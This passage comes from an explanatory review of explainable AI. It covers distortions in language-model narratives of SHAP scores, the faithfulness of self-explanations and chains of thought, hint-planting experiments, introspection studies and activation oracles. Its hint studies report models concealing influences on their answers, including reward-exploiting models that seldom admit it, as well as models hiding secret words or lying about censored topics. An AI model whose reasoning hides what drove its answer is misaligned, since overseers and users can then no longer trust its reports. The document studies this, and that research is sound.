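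They also tried a language model as the judge, and it agreed with the human labels about 90% of the time. A judge that approved every reply would have agreed about as often, because people had labeled more than 91% of the replies faithful.

### The 30-person study

Nguyen and colleagues then recruited 30 lay participants online to answer nine multiple-choice questions with each of two versions of TalkToModel: the original and one in which SimXAI replaced the conversational layer, which interprets questions and writes replies. Both versions used the same diabetes classifier and explanation methods.

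| | Original TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct answers, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Chat turns | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Chat time | 7.4 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| Participants' rating of response accuracy (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 4.47 |

The improvement is large by either count, and 80% of participants preferred the SimXAI version. This is good evidence that people can retrieve the output of explanation tools much more reliably when a language model runs the conversation.

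SimXAI also changed how questions are interpreted, so it is harder to tell how much of the gain came from better wording. The change in interpretation probably accounts for much of the gain, because some of the questions were follow-ups such as "How about this patient's BMI value?", which TalkToModel's rules handle badly. Healthcare workers in the earlier study by Slack and colleagues did far better with TalkToModel.

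As in that earlier study, the marking scheme treated the tools' output as correct, so the scores don't show whether that output described the model accurately. Participants rated the responses as more accurate with SimXAI. They were partly right, since SimXAI misread fewer of their questions, but the attributions behind the replies were no more accurate than before.

### Five ways to distort a result

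Suppose that a diabetes model uses three features and that SHAP gives the following (invented) scores for a patient:

| Feature | Patient's value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 168 | +0.21 |
| BMI | 34 | +0.08 |
| Age | 52 | −0.05 |

The model's average estimate is 0.35, and adding the three scores to it gives this patient's estimate, 0.59. An accurate summary would be: "The model estimates her risk at 59%, compared with 35% for the average patient. Her glucose raised the estimate most, her BMI raised it a little, and her age lowered it slightly." A summary of these numbers can be wrong in at least five ways.

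| Distortion | Example | What the scores show |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign | "Her age raised the estimate." | Age lowered it |
| Wrong rank | "Her BMI was the main factor." | Glucose had the largest effect |
| Invented value | "Her glucose of 186 raised the estimate." | Her glucose is 168 |
| Omitted feature | "Her glucose and BMI raised the estimate." | Age, the only feature that lowered it, is missing |
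| Claim about the world | "Losing weight would lower her risk of diabetes." | The scores describe only the model's estimate |

A claim about the world is the easiest of these to miss because it may well be true. The score of +0.08 measures only her BMI's contribution to this estimate. A doctor may have good reasons to recommend losing weight, but they come from medical research, not from this table.

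*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Serafim and colleagues (2025) for the similar finding that language models over-interpret explanations, leave things out and invent causal claims.

### How often language models get it wrong

Early studies of language-model narratives were encouraging. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, found that over 90% of a general audience considered narratives based on SHAP convincing. People who read the narratives also answered comprehension questions about credit decisions correctly more often than those who saw only the SHAP values. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, used one language model to write narratives and another to grade them for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The narratives scored well, particularly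 when the writing model was given a few good examples, although grading was difficult in complex domains.

The comprehension result is useful, but a convincing narrative may still be false, and a grade from a language model depends on how well that model detects errors. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, compared the statements in each narrative with the SHAP values behind it. They trained classifiers on four datasets covering loans, employment and education, and selected 100 people per dataset whose predictions led to an unfavourable decision. Five language models then explained each decision to the person concerned. The prompt contained the person's details, the averages for accepted applicants, and the three most important features with their SHAP values, so the models had the correct values to report.

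| Language model | Wrong sign | Wrong rank | Wrong value | Top-three feature omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.4% | 7.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6% | 9.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Mistral Large | 10.3% | 19.5% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.8% | 27.5% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 23.8% | 27.2% | 7.1% | 5.7% |

The two smallest models reversed the sign of about a quarter of the features they described. Organisations that want to keep personal data on their own computers will often choose a small model, so these errors matter even though better models exist. SimXAI's language model is smaller than Ministral 14B, yet its replies preserved the tool's output more than 91% of the time. But many of SimXAI's questions asked for simple facts, such as a prediction, whereas these narratives had to explain bad news.

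That pressure to make sense of a decision explains most of the sign errors. In 86% of them, the language model gave a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements *plausible falsehoods*. In the loan data, for instance, having no checking account lowered the estimated risk, which sounds wrong, and GPT-4o mini never described this effect correctly. In the employment data, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but the same model reversed this in 37 of 39 cases.

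The pneumonia model that lowered its estimate for patients with asthma would cause the same problem. A language model is trained on many texts in which asthma is bad for the lungs, so it is likely to "correct" the contribution that the doctor most needs to hear about. Average error rates understate this problem because the errors occur mainly on surprising results, and most results aren't surprising.

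Some narratives also invented reasons. For a third of the students in the sample, all three top features pointed towards passing, but the model still assigned them to remedial classes. An honest explanation would have mentioned the threshold for assignment, a predicted failure probability of only 10%. Instead, two of the language models described strengths as weaknesses, writing that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts. It wrote that employees with outside job offers had received few offers, and treated this as a possible sign of low confidence.

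Particular feature values trigger these errors, so groups that have those values more often receive more errors. In the employment data, GPT-4o mini gave the right sign for the most important feature for 70% of the men but only 37% of the women, who more often had one to five years of experience. Hiding sex and age from the language model doesn't solve this, since the errors come from the other features. In this dataset, hiding them made GPT-4o mini misstate more values for women and younger employees.

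A narrative can also give some people a less complete explanation without saying anything false. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained law school rejections, it gave 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role. Narratives were limited to 250 words, and those with the disclaimer covered fewer than half as many of the applicant's other features as those without it.

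All these figures concern SHAP. Martens and colleagues also wrote narratives for counterfactuals, and *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that 90% of general users found these narratives more convincing than the counterfactuals alone. That figure measures plausibility, not how often the narratives contain errors. Errors should be easier to catch here than in SHAP narratives, because anyone with access to the model can make the described change and see whether the prediction flips.

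### Checking each claim against the table

Van den Bulck and colleagues measured errors with a method that Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, had proposed. A second language model reads the narrative without seeing the SHAP values and records the rank, sign and value that the text gives for each feature. Ordinary software then compares the record with the SHAP table. Suppose the patient above receives this explanation:

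"The model rates her risk as high mainly because of her glucose. Her BMI and her age of 52 also raised the estimate, so losing weight would lower her risk of diabetes."

It contains a reversed sign and a claim about the world. The checker would produce something like this:

| Claim in the text | Extracted | SHAP table | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose is the main reason | rank 1, +, no value | rank 1, +, 168 | Match |
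| BMI raised the estimate | rank 2, +, no value | rank 2, +, 34 | Match |
| Age of 52 raised the estimate | rank 3, +, 52 | rank 3, −, 52 | Wrong sign |
| Losing weight would lower her risk | nothing | nothing | Not checked |

The software catches the error about age but misses the advice about weight because the record has no field for it. A broader checker could list every claim and flag those the table doesn't support. A language model would again have to judge which of the flagged claims are harmless, such as a remark that doctors often measure glucose.

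The method works well for rank and sign. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues deliberately produced narratives with wrong ranks or signs, and the checker flagged all of them. It also flagged eight of 60 other narratives, and seven of those eight contained mistakes or ambiguous wording. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

A checker can also help repair the text. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with 100 narratives chosen from the worst of four runs. Each narrative covered the four most important features in its case. The checker found errors in about 30 and reported them to a language model, which rewrote the narratives and submitted them for another check. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, only three narratives still had reported errors after two revisions. A majority vote among five different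 checkers reduced this to one.

The checker guides the rewriting and also scores the result, so any error it misses stays in the text and is not counted. Vagueness can also improve the score. If a narrative mentions "many" absences without a number, the checker records no value, and He and Martens count this as correct.

### What the safeguards cost

Making a narrative easier to check tends to make it stiffer. In He and Martens's study, a narrative explaining a prediction about a football award said that one feature had "slightly" improved the team's chances and called another a "minor" boost. This reads smoothly, but some checkers couldn't tell which feature ranked higher. The revised version called them the "second most impactful factor" and the "third most important feature", which is clearer but reads more like a list.

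Improving the flow of a narrative can also make it less accurate. When He and Martens added a language model solely to improve the flow, rank accuracy with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 90.5% to 86.0%, and 28 narratives still had reported errors at the end. The added model's suggestions included grouping similar features, which changed their order, and reversing a feature's effect to fit common sense.

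Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend fixed output formats as another safeguard. The language model might have to supply a feature, a direction and a rank, which software can check before turning them into a sentence. This rules out most of the distortions in the table above, but enough restrictions turn the output back into a template. The format also does not allow a remark that an effect is surprising, or a comparison with the patient discussed a minute earlier, unless the designer anticipated it.

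Showing the numbers beside the text takes little effort and doesn't restrict the wording. It helps readers who can interpret them, but most people outside the field don't know what a SHAP value of −0.05 means. If software added a column that says "raised" or "lowered" next to each feature, almost anyone could notice when the text gets the direction of an effect wrong. Readers would still have to check the column, though, and they have little reason to when the text is fluent.

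For many questions, a mixture seems better than any of these alone. A template could supply the sentence that reports the result, while the language model interprets the question and writes the surrounding text. Nguyen and colleagues compared only the two complete conversational layers, so we can't tell from their study how much of SimXAI's advantage such a system would keep.

### Leaving the judgement to the user

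ECHO (Vanbrabant and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to call explanation tools, but it relies on the user to judge the answers. Its designers concede, in a passage that Nguyen and colleagues quote, that the process "might not always result in a helpful or correct answer". They recommend keeping a person involved so that the language model can try again until the answer is satisfactory.

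Nguyen and colleagues object that users are likely to be satisfied with any plausible answer, when the purpose of an explanation is to show how the model really works. They are right that a user's satisfaction doesn't show that an answer is faithful, but users can still usefully reject answers that are confusing, too long or about the wrong patient.

The pneumonia case shows how retrying could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A doctor asks about the patient with asthma, and the system correctly replies that asthma lowered the estimated risk. This looks like a mistake to the doctor, who asks it to try again. The language model is biased toward the answer the doctor expects, so on the second attempt it may well write that asthma raised the risk. The doctor is satisfied and stops asking. Checking both answers against the computed explanation would have shown that only the first was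 correct.

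## Asking a language model to explain its own answers

A user can ask a language model why it gave an answer instead of using a separate explanation method. The self-explanation arrives in seconds, in ordinary language and at whatever level of detail the user wants, and no designer has to foresee the question. Other methods are also at their weakest on language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that methods such as LIME require so much computation that they are hard to apply to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and that few people have the expertise to study a model's internal computations.

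None of this is evidence that the explanation is faithful. A language model writes an explanation one token at a time, like any other text, and keeps no separate record of how it produced the answer. Its training rewards replies that people find coherent and helpful, but doesn't check explanations against the computation they are supposed to describe. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

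They also argue that a model has no access to the process behind its answer, but this seems too strong. Today's language models are transformers, whose attention layers carry information from earlier parts of the text to later ones, so some of the internal state that produced the answer remains available while the model writes the explanation. Only experiments can show whether the explanation uses it.

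### Carrying the one

In one small case, researchers could compare a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They built a stand-in for the model from 30 million components called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. The stand-in approximately reproduces the model's internal activity, and they used it to map which features activated which others in producing an answer.

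The map showed two parallel routes that together gave 95. In the approximate route, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". In the other, which dealt only with the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation and found the same parallel routes as before.

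Carrying the 1 is a correct way to add and does give 95, so checking the explanation step by step would not have revealed that the model used a different method. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do arithmetic through training that adjusted its internal connections until it produced the right answers.

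This is a single case, the stand-in is imperfect, and the researchers got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But they did check that the features affect the model's output. The "6 plus 9" feature also helps the model date an article in volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, which it does by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

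A wrong explanation of how a model did a sum does no harm. But a model that diagnoses a patient could also explain its answer wrongly, citing symptoms that support the diagnosis when a remark by the referring doctor decided its answer.

### Reasoning written before the answer

The explanation about carrying came after the answer, so it can't have influenced what the model answered. A model can also write out its reasoning first, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, and developers train reasoning models to do this at length. Because the model processes this text again as it continues, the reasoning can affect the answer, so it is more likely to describe how the model got there. The description can still be wrong, since the model may reach an answer some other way and then write steps that lead up to it.

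Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes both faithful and unfaithful explanations. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps matched its internal ones, which included finding the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, so this doesn't prove that no calculation took place. When given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. A reader who saw only the text could not have told which explanations were faithful.

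Most users can't trace a model's features, but they can sometimes test its stated reason by changing the input. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked GPT-5.2 whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. If the model had followed only that principle, it would have continued straight both times.

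### Planting a hint

Researchers have applied the same idea on a large scale by planting an influence in the prompt and checking whether the model reports it. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different, usually wrong, option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
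4. Count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Since only the hint changed, the researchers know at least one true reason for the new answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the approach to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that cues such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that reasoning is faithful. Training that rewarded only correct outcomes raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When training taught the models to exploit hints for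 reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. He used 498 questions and adapted the six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times in response to the five kinds of hint that added text. A language model acting as judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it had little to do with a model's size. It also depended on the hint:

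| What the hint claimed | Switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question mark this as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

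The two hints at the top most resemble everyday conversation, in which people often tell a chatbot what they or an expert think, or remind it of what it wrote earlier. These were also the influences least often acknowledged in the reasoning.

The new figures are higher than those of Chen and colleagues, but they don't show that models have become more open about the hints they use. DeepSeek-R1's rate of acknowledging hints rose from 39% in the earlier study to 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the difference comes from his more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possibly updates to the model.

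The standard matters because reasoning can mention a hint without admitting to relying on it. A model might note the professor's opinion, then work through the chemistry and present that as the reason for its answer. Young's judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. He also tried a method that first searched for telltale phrases and asked other judges only when it found none. For the professor hint, that method gave a rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the judge.

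A keyword search also found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this difference as suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to choose an option, so they had little reason to mention the hint in a short reply. Whatever the cause, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn that the hint influenced it.

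*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether prompting could fix this in 11 models available in December 2025. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials, and GPT-5.2 did so in only 2%. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. These rates are not comparable with Young's because they include trials in which the hint had no effect, where leaving it out is not unfaithful.

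When Mehta asked afterwards whether the models had noticed a hint, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. He concludes that they saw the hints and chose not to report them. But the question was leading, and the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could have found it only after being asked.

Telling the models to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but it also reduced accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models follow the hints more often. Mehta counted false reports in 68.2% of the trials with no hint. That figure may be too high, because his software searched for words such as "hint" and "notice", and a reply that correctly reported no hint could contain both. Even so, a user who presses a model to admit an influence may get an admission whether or not the influence existed.

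### Incomplete or unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that hint experiments treat an omission as a falsehood. Any short account of a model leaves things out, so reasoning that doesn't mention the hint might be incomplete but still describe other things that affected the answer.

Their main experiments used three small models with three to eight billion parameters. By the usual count, at least 80% of the switched answers came with unfaithful reasoning. They then replaced this reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with one type of hint. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions it, by changing what the model writes.

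To separate incompleteness from unfaithfulness, they had the models generate up to 128 responses to each question. If a model leaves out the hint only for brevity, some of its responses should include it. They measured the chance that at least one of $k$ responses does:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, and $c$ is the number of those that mention the hint. The measure is an average over questions. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 0.9 at $k=16$, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts made almost no difference.

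The high score doesn't mean a user is likely to see the hint mentioned, because a user normally gets only one response. If only 10 of 100 responses mention the hint, the chance of seeing a mention is 0.10 for one response and 0.84 for sixteen. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. But the hint changed the answer, so a summary can't safely omit it. A doctor who asked why the model changed its diagnosis would want to know that a colleague's opinion had led to the change.

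Developers also use written reasoning to monitor models for bad behaviour. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that reasoning can be very useful for this without being fully faithful, as long as it tends to reveal the behaviour that overseers care about. An overseer who reads thousands of transcripts can learn a lot even if many omit something, but someone asking about a single decision has only one transcript and needs it to be right.

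Anthropic acknowledged in its model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Mayne and colleagues quote, that it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues expect hint tests to become less informative, because stronger models will stop following the hints, leaving few switched answers to examine. The models Young tested still switched to the hinted option, each in 20% to 45% of trials on average.

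### What a model can report about itself

Other experiments show that self-reports sometimes do draw on a model's internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model could detect a known concept added to its activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern to the activations while the model answered whether it detected an injected thought.

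An answer counted as correct only if it was coherent, named the concept, and reported an injected thought before using the word for the concept. The order matters because a model that has already started writing about dust could infer the injection from its own text. At the best injection strength and location, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard versions of the models never reported one. The injections also didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

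These results are good evidence of a real but unreliable ability in a very artificial setting. The prompt told the model that injections were possible. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the concept. Even the correct reports often included details, such as how intense the thought felt, that he could not verify and the model may have made up.

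Another of Lindsey's experiments tested after-the-fact explanations more directly. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply, where it made no sense, and then asked the model about it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, the model answered that the word was intentional. Its explanation therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state and not only on the visible text, so the model can at least sometimes use information from that state. But tampering with that state can also lead the model to claim an intention it never had.

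*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* likewise found moderate rates of detection with no false reports, across a range of prompts. The ability came from the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Disabling the internal patterns linked to refusing requests improved detection by about 50%, so a model may be able to detect more than its ordinary replies show.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. They typically gave the model a prompt and asked what the second character of its reply would be, or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money. They could check each prediction by running the prompt. Before special training, models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common response. Training GPT-4o on examples of its own behaviour raised its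 average accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%.

They also trained a second model on the first model's behaviour and found that it predicted that behaviour less accurately than the first model did. Llama 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed to match. The advantage of self-prediction was limited to simple tasks, however, and disappeared for long outputs such as stories. The questions were also only about what the model would do, which a user can usually find out more reliably by running it, and not about why it would do it.

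*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reached a negative result in another area. Unlike the earlier comparison, it controlled for how similar two models' internal predictions were. This control matters because a model could predict its own behavior better than a very different model does without introspecting. If a similar model could predict that behavior just as well, the advantage would come from the similarity between the two models.

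Ordinary explanations also provide some evidence of self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even when those models were stronger.

Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closest to the question that users usually ask. They trained language models to make decisions by giving particular weights to different attributes. For example, a model might learn to choose between flats by giving natural light twice the weight of rent. When asked, the models could accurately report how much weight they gave each attribute. Training on such reports made them more accurate, including for decisions that the models had not been trained to make in this way. The result covers only decisions that a few numbers can describe, but those numbers are what a user wants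 when asking what mattered most. The researchers could grade the reports because they knew the weights in advance. Nobody knows the true weights for most decisions a language model makes, so there are no correct answers to train on.

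## Training language models to report on internal activations

To train a model to report on activations, researchers need questions with known answers. They can plant a fact in the explained model's prompt, run an experiment on the explained model and record the result, or hide some text and ask the model being trained to recover it.

All these methods use the fact that a language model turns every word into a long list of numbers before processing it. Activations are also lists of numbers, so a second language model can take them in the places where words would normally go. Training the second model has three steps:

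1. Run the explained model on some text and copy its activations from one layer, usually near the middle.
2. Insert these activations into the second model's input, followed by a question in ordinary words.
3. Adjust the second model until it gives the known answer.

A user can then supply activations from new text and ask new questions. The second model usually starts as a copy of the model being explained.

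### Planting the answer

In *LatentQA*, first released in 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) put the information needed for the answers in the explained model's prompt. In one example, they tell the model to imagine that it is a pirate and then ask what colour the sky is. It replies, "It be blue, matey." Another language model writes a question about this behaviour, "How will the assistant speak?", and the answer, "Like a pirate." A model called the decoder receives the explained model's activations and the question, and learns to produce the answer.

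The decoder could take a shortcut by reading the word "pirate" from the activations recorded at that word. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues sometimes supplied only the activations from the question about the sky, which still contain traces of the instruction passed on by the attention layers. The full training set had 16,732 items, each giving the explained model a persona, a goal or some information to use.

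In one test, the explained model had a hidden instruction to pretend to be one of 25 scientists. The decoder received only activations from the user's messages and had to name the scientist's most famous discovery. GPT-4 then used the decoder's answers to identify the scientist. This scored 18.7 percentage points higher than showing GPT-4 the whole conversation. An earlier method, which inserts activations into a copy of the model without the decoder's training, scored 77.3 points below the decoder, so the training made a large difference.

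The result is good evidence that activations can reveal things a conversation does not. But a persona is a simple fact, and we can know that a model represents something without knowing whether the representation affected its output.

### Learning from experiments on the model

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) came closer to addressing questions about causes. They trained an *explainer* to answer three types of question, using existing methods for studying a model's internal workings to produce the training answers.

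| Question | How the researchers get the training answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What does this internal feature respond to? | Find the description that best predicts when the feature is active | A feature active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" responds to city names |
| What happens if we swap an activation? | Replace it with one from another input and finish the run | With an activation from a sentence about Rome, "Paris is the capital of" may lead to "Italy" |
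| What happens if we delete part of the input? | Delete it and run the model again | Without the line "Hint: B", the answer changes |

The third type needs only the input text and no inserted activation. The training loss has the same form for all three:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p\,(T(M,q)\mid q)\bigr]$$

Here $q$ is a question about the explained model $M$, $T(M,q)$ is the existing method's answer, $p$ is the probability that the explainer assigns to this answer, and $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over questions. The loss for a question is about 0.11 if the explainer gives the method's answer a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gives it a probability of 0.1. Training therefore pushes the explainer towards the method's answer, whether or not that answer is true.

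Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a model is explained best by a copy of itself. With Qwen3-8B as the explained model, the share of answers that were exactly right was:

| Explainer | Swapped activation | Deleted hint |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The last column is relevant to the earlier experiments in which models failed to mention hints. Li and colleagues chose the questions so that the hint changed the answer about half the time, but the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases. Training corrected most of this underprediction. But the hints were as plain as "Hint: A", so the result may not extend to subtler influences, such as a remark by a colleague.

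The copy also did better than a much larger model. The trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for describing the original model's features, judged by similarity to reference descriptions. Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 after the researchers trained a conversion between the two models' activations. The copy was further ahead on complete activations from ordinary text, where descriptions were scored by how well they predicted the model's activity. It scored 49.7, and the larger model with the conversion scored 33.8.

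Li and colleagues call this advantage privileged access, but it doesn't require anything like self-awareness. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the explained model, did about as well as the copy. The researchers suggest that an explainer does better the more its own activations resemble those it explains, and a copy's activations resemble them most. The advantage is still useful because reference descriptions are expensive to produce, and the copy reached 71% of its final score on them after training on only 0.8% of the features.

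The explainer also has the weaknesses of the methods that produced its training answers. Swaps and deletions reliably show the effect of the change being tested, but they test only one change at a time. In the earlier loan example, even an explainer trained perfectly on deletions could lead the applicant to think that neither income nor collateral mattered.

Feature descriptions are less reliable because the automated methods that produce them make mistakes. The explainer's descriptions predicted the features' activity slightly better than the reference descriptions did (45.1 against 43.3), which Li and colleagues attribute to noise in the references. Training on many examples can average out random errors, but it can't remove an error that the reference method makes consistently, and a test against the same references would score that error as correct. Li and colleagues warn that such explanations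 "must always be validated against more rigorous techniques in high-stakes scenarios".

### Activation oracles

*Activation Oracles* describes an attempt to train one model to answer any question about activations. The model was trained on about a million examples of three kinds. Some came from LatentQA. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, adapted from seven existing datasets. In the third kind, the model received the activations from a stretch of text and had to produce up to 20 tokens that came before or after it. No one has to write the answers for this third kind, so researchers can make as many of these examples as they like.

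The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. At placeholder $i$, the researchers add the explained model's activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$:

$$h_i' = h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The double bars denote the size of a list of numbers. The formula scales every inserted activation to the size of the oracle's own, so the oracle can handle activations from different layers without special adjustment.

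The most interesting tests involved secrets that did not appear in the prompt. Researchers had trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, even though its training included no activations from models altered in this way. The best other method that used the model's internals named it 4% of the time. But on one of three secret-keeping tests, a method that used only prompts did better than the oracle.

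This accuracy is still too low for someone who needs to rely on a single answer, and the researchers acknowledge that the oracle often gives an answer even when its confidence is low.

### Text inversion

An oracle can also answer correctly without learning anything about how the explained model works. In *text inversion*, the oracle reconstructs the explained model's input from the activations and answers from that text, as any reader could. Much of its training develops this ability, since about 600,000 of the million examples reward it for recovering nearby words.

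Suppose a doctor tells a medical chatbot that a colleague suspects pneumonia, and the chatbot diagnoses pneumonia. An oracle that recovers the colleague's opinion could report that this opinion swayed the diagnosis, whether or not it did. The report would be a guess based on the conversation, even though it would sound like a discovery about the chatbot.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raised this concern about earlier systems and introduced a test called PersonaQA. Researchers train a model on facts about fictional people, then give the oracle the model's activations on a prompt that contains only a person's name. LatentQA decoders did not do significantly better than chance. *Activation Oracles* reports that, on a re-created version of the test, the new oracles recovered facts such as a person's favourite food about 14% of the time for open models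 and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The new oracles must therefore have read something beyond the prompt, though not dependably.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the published oracles on Qwen3 models while the models reasoned through problems. A language model acting as judge rated 49.4% of the oracles' responses as vague or generic. The specific responses often contained invented details. In one counting problem, an oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA", which were unrelated to the question.

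They then designed a test that text inversion could not pass. They wrote 25 pairs of problems. In each pair, one problem was complete and the other lacked a necessary fact. They collected 54 neutral phrases that appeared in the reasoning for both versions, such as "That means we only need to". The words were identical, but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

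In another test, Jakkli and colleagues edited a model's earlier reasoning so that the model would change course for a different reason, then gave the oracle the activations from the same words as before. Whenever the oracle updated its explanation correctly, it repeated a keyword that appeared just before those words.

The oracle may also answer from its own knowledge. Qwen3 models often refuse to discuss topics censored in China, or lie about them. Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle what the model was hiding. It gave informative answers, but it revealed censored information even more readily when they supplied no activations.

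Some of the poor results reflect how researchers used the oracles. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle whether a model had tailored its answer to please the user. The oracle answered "no" so often that its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. Yet when a case that involved pleasing the user was compared with one that didn't, the oracle gave "yes" a higher probability in the first case 83% of the time. An explanation system could recover some of the useful information in these probabilities by lowering the threshold for answering "yes".

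### Better training and fewer answers

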